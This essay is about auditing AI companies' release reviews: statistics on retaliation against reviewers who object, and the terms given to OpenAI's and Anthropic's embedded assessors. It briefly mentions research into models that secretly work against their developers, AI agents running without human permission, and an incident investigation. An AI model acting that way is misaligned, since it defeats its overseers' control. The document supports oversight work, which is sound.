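A record without a single negative recommendation may mean that the models were safe or that the reviewers kept quiet about their objections. If a team with no fear of retaliation would object to one model in ten, it would approve 20 releases in a row about 12% of the time and 40 in a row about 1.5% of the time. So 40 straight approvals look suspicious. But if the company builds safer models, and such a team would object to one in 50, 40 straight approvals would happen about 45% of the time.

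The auditor therefore can't interpret the approvals without an independent idea of how good the models were. An outside laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests, as back-checkers did for pollution audits in Gujarat. If the laboratory keeps finding faults that the reviewers didn't report, the reviewers are either missing them or hiding them.

A board committee could also test the review by having a model with a deliberately weakened safeguard submitted to it. Only a director and a trusted engineer would know, and both would be ready to stop the launch. If the reviewers object, the committee can trace their warning up the management chain and see how much of it reaches the top. If they approve the model, the committee still has to find out whether they missed the fault or kept quiet about it. A company couldn't do this often, because it wastes weeks of other people's work and reviewers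 may resent the deception.

### Three departures among six objectors

Suppose a company has made 40 releases, each with a different lead reviewer. Six of the reviewers objected, and three of them (50%) left within a year, compared with five of the other 34 (15%). That difference looks like strong evidence of retaliation.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance alone could produce such a gap. If the 40 names were written on slips of paper, with the eight people who left marked, the test would give the probability of drawing at least three marked slips in six random draws without replacement.

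There are 3,838,380 ways to draw six slips from 40, and 314,300 of them include three or more of the eight, so the probability is about 8% (p = 0.08). This is a one-sided test, which checks only whether objectors left more often. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

The 8% is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if objecting had nothing to do with leaving. It is not the chance that the company is innocent, which also depends on everything else the auditor knows about the company.

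With so few objectors, one more or one fewer departure changes the result a lot. The figure would be 28% if only two of the six had left, and 1.6% if four had. The test can also easily miss a real effect. Even if objecting raised a reviewer's chance of leaving from 15% to 50%, a company with these numbers would get a result below 5% less than 40% of the time. So a chief executive who announces that the difference "isn't significant" hasn't ruled out retaliation.

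More releases would help. If the same rates held over 80 releases, with six of 12 objectors leaving and ten of the other 68, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But collecting that many releases could take years, and the next objector needs an answer sooner. Looking at more outcomes is quicker but raises the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who separately tests pay, bonuses, promotions, duties and departures has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the five are unrelated and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. She should decide which outcome matters most before she sees the data.

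The auditor's time is better spent examining the three departures one by one. Perhaps one reviewer had accepted a university post before she saw the model, another lost her job in a reorganisation that abolished only her position, and the third resigned after eight months without a review to lead. The auditor can learn nothing about retaliation from the first departure, but she needs to investigate the other two properly. She should ask the same questions about the five who left without objecting, since the company may abolish many positions. She should also check on the three objectors who stayed.

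Even a very small p-value for the link between objecting and leaving wouldn't prove retaliation. A reviewer who already has another job offer has less to lose by objecting, so the plan to leave may have caused the objection.

### Internal auditors, compliance reviewers and embedded assessors

Three kinds of people could do this checking. Schuett recommends an internal audit team of employees who report to the board. Homewood and colleagues propose a third-party compliance review, in which outsiders check whether the company has followed its own safety framework. An embedded assessor is a researcher from an outside organisation who works inside the company and examines its models and safety work.

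| | Internal audit | Third-party compliance review | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, ideally from a budget the board sets | Usually the company, as a client | The company, or the assessor's own organisation |
| What they see | Potentially everything, including pay and personnel files | The records and staff that the contract covers | Models, training data, internal systems and some staff |
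| What they may publish | Usually nothing, because they report to the board | Usually a conclusion that the company has agreed to release | From full findings with redactions down to only what the company approves |
| What they are best placed to find out | Whether objectors' careers suffered | Whether leaders followed the override rules | Whether the reviewers' technical findings were right |

No single type of checker can cover everything. An internal auditor can open the bonus records, but the public has to rely on the board's account of her findings. An embedded assessor can tell the public that a safeguard fails, but may never learn that a reviewer lost her next assignment after reporting the same failure. A company could combine the two approaches by having the internal auditor compile the career records and an outsider check a sample.

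The row on pay also leaves out large differences. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free computing. It can afford this because it has other backers. Its list of METR updates records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, became Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators argued against such ties. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee.

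### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's first embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, focus on models during training and use inside the company. Each of the four organisations has its own subject and terms, which thezvi describes at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
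| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce, which tests AI systems | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about models that only OpenAI uses |

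The rules on employee conversations matter most to a reviewer. Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish an employee's remarks only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo has independent evidence. This works well for technical claims. If an engineer says a monitor was switched off in June, Apollo can look for the logs. The rule works badly for a remark like "I was afraid to object", because logs wouldn't show that and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a remark, but in a small team even that might reveal who had spoken.

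OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If they disagree about a passage, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing but can't judge which side was right. An independent person with permission to read the passage could settle such disputes better.

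OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Readers might learn from a disclosure that an assessor owns shares in the company. A cool-off period normally makes someone wait before moving between the assessor and the company, so that she isn't assessing her next employer. Goodfire's case shows why both are needed. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might one day accept such an offer has a lot to gain from staying on good terms with OpenAI.

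Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams that assess it. If OpenAI can turn people down without giving a reason, it can keep out a researcher who embarrassed it in an earlier assessment, although a company does need some control over who enters its offices.

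Critics objected mainly to the assessors' limited access to employees. In an NPR story republished by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. She also objected to the assessors' lack of access to Slack, and said that staff interviews "help you find your blind spots". HeadTopics also reports that Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, contrasted employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job".

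OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards for such work and also defended the access it was giving. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said access could also include source code, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

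Ahmad and Von Arx can both be right, because an evaluator can have deep access to a company's models without having access to its employees. Apollo needs training checkpoints more than employees' informal conversations to find out whether a model deceives its developers, but it would need those conversations to find out whether reviewers can say no. Slack would still be an imperfect source, since employees who know that outsiders are reading it may have their frankest conversations elsewhere.

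None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi notes, so none would normally compare a reviewer's recommendation with the release decision. A second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to start in early 2027, comes closest. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform release decisions. If it goes ahead, Transluce should ask for the results that supported a delay and find out what happened to them.

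### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic gave METR considerably more access a month before OpenAI's announcement. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

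Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in a few categories, Hindustan Times reports. An Anthropic employee can therefore assume that she may talk to METR unless the subject is off limits, while an OpenAI employee may first have to find out whether she is on the list.

The excluded categories are customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter a lot to a reviewer who is dismissed. If Anthropic's lawyers advised on her dismissal, METR might be able to read her safety report but not the file on why she lost her job. A board could deal with this by giving METR the dates, the stated reason and the name of the person who decided, while keeping the legal advice private.

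Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
- At the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar publishing rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Although a company can reasonably want to see how a new partner handles secrets, SecureBio now has to write a frank review for the company that will decide whether it moves to the next tier. An internal reviewer is in much the same position before her annual appraisal.

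Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives two examples of independence: holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. METR fits that description better than Accenture does.

As written, METR's terms at Anthropic are the best available for finding out how a company treats its reviewers, because they cover the company's practices as well as its models. METR would still have to choose to investigate the subject, and its past work for Anthropic has mostly concerned technical risk. For a 2025 review of a risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. The same methods would suit a study of how objections reach senior management.

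### The White House accord

Both companies had promised outside assessment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the executives' companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

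The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team with the power to check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the committee also has to make sure someone fixes the problems.

The last layer is promising because an auditor who reports to the board committee doesn't have to go through the executives whose decisions she is checking. But the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor, a testing method, how much an auditor can see, who pays her or what she may publish. They are to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may settle some of these questions later.

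Under the accord, the auditor judges whether controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A company could pass the audit while punishing every reviewer who objected, as long as those systems worked. The signatories could close this gap by counting the release review as one of the controls. The auditor would then have to check whether a negative recommendation can reach the committee and what happens to the reviewer who makes it.

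### Outsiders who need the company's goodwill

An assessor who takes no money from a company still needs access to its models and documents, and its permission to come back. This dependence is a conflict of interest by the standard that applies to reviewers, whether or not it changes what she writes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

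METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on AI companies affects its reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies couldn't veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so METR might have had to publish without the worst case and without disclosing the omission. METR wrote that its need for good relationships affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

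Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator who needs the company's goodwill may demand stronger proof for an unflattering claim than for a flattering one. In the same way, a nervous reviewer might rerun only the tests that gave alarming results.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence can affect a report and how far an evaluator can resist it. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged that they hadn't wanted to deter other companies from inviting evaluators after an incident. But they stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and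 published a report that badly embarrassed OpenAI. Their dependence evidently didn't silence them, but outsiders can't tell how much milder it made the wording.

In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people favoured the side they worked for even when they were paid a flat fee. An assessor with a desk at Anthropic doesn't work for Anthropic, but after a year of shared lunches she may find its explanations easier to believe. Replacing part of the team each year would help, but the team would lose people who know the systems.

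Some measures against leaks would make evaluators more dependent on the companies they study. Reuters describes a proposal to bar an evaluator embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but the evaluator would have no other company to study if that one ended the arrangement. Applying the bar to individual researchers instead of their whole organisation would protect most of the secrets and let the organisation keep working with other companies after a dispute with one.

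More than 200 researchers have asked in a public letter for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last request shows how closely an outside assessor's position can resemble an internal reviewer's. A company that dislikes a report can retaliate without dismissing anyone, by offering a narrower scope next year or taking three weeks to answer an email. A contract could make this harder by fixing the assessor's access for three years, letting only the board committee reduce it, and allowing the assessor to announce any reduction on the day it happens.
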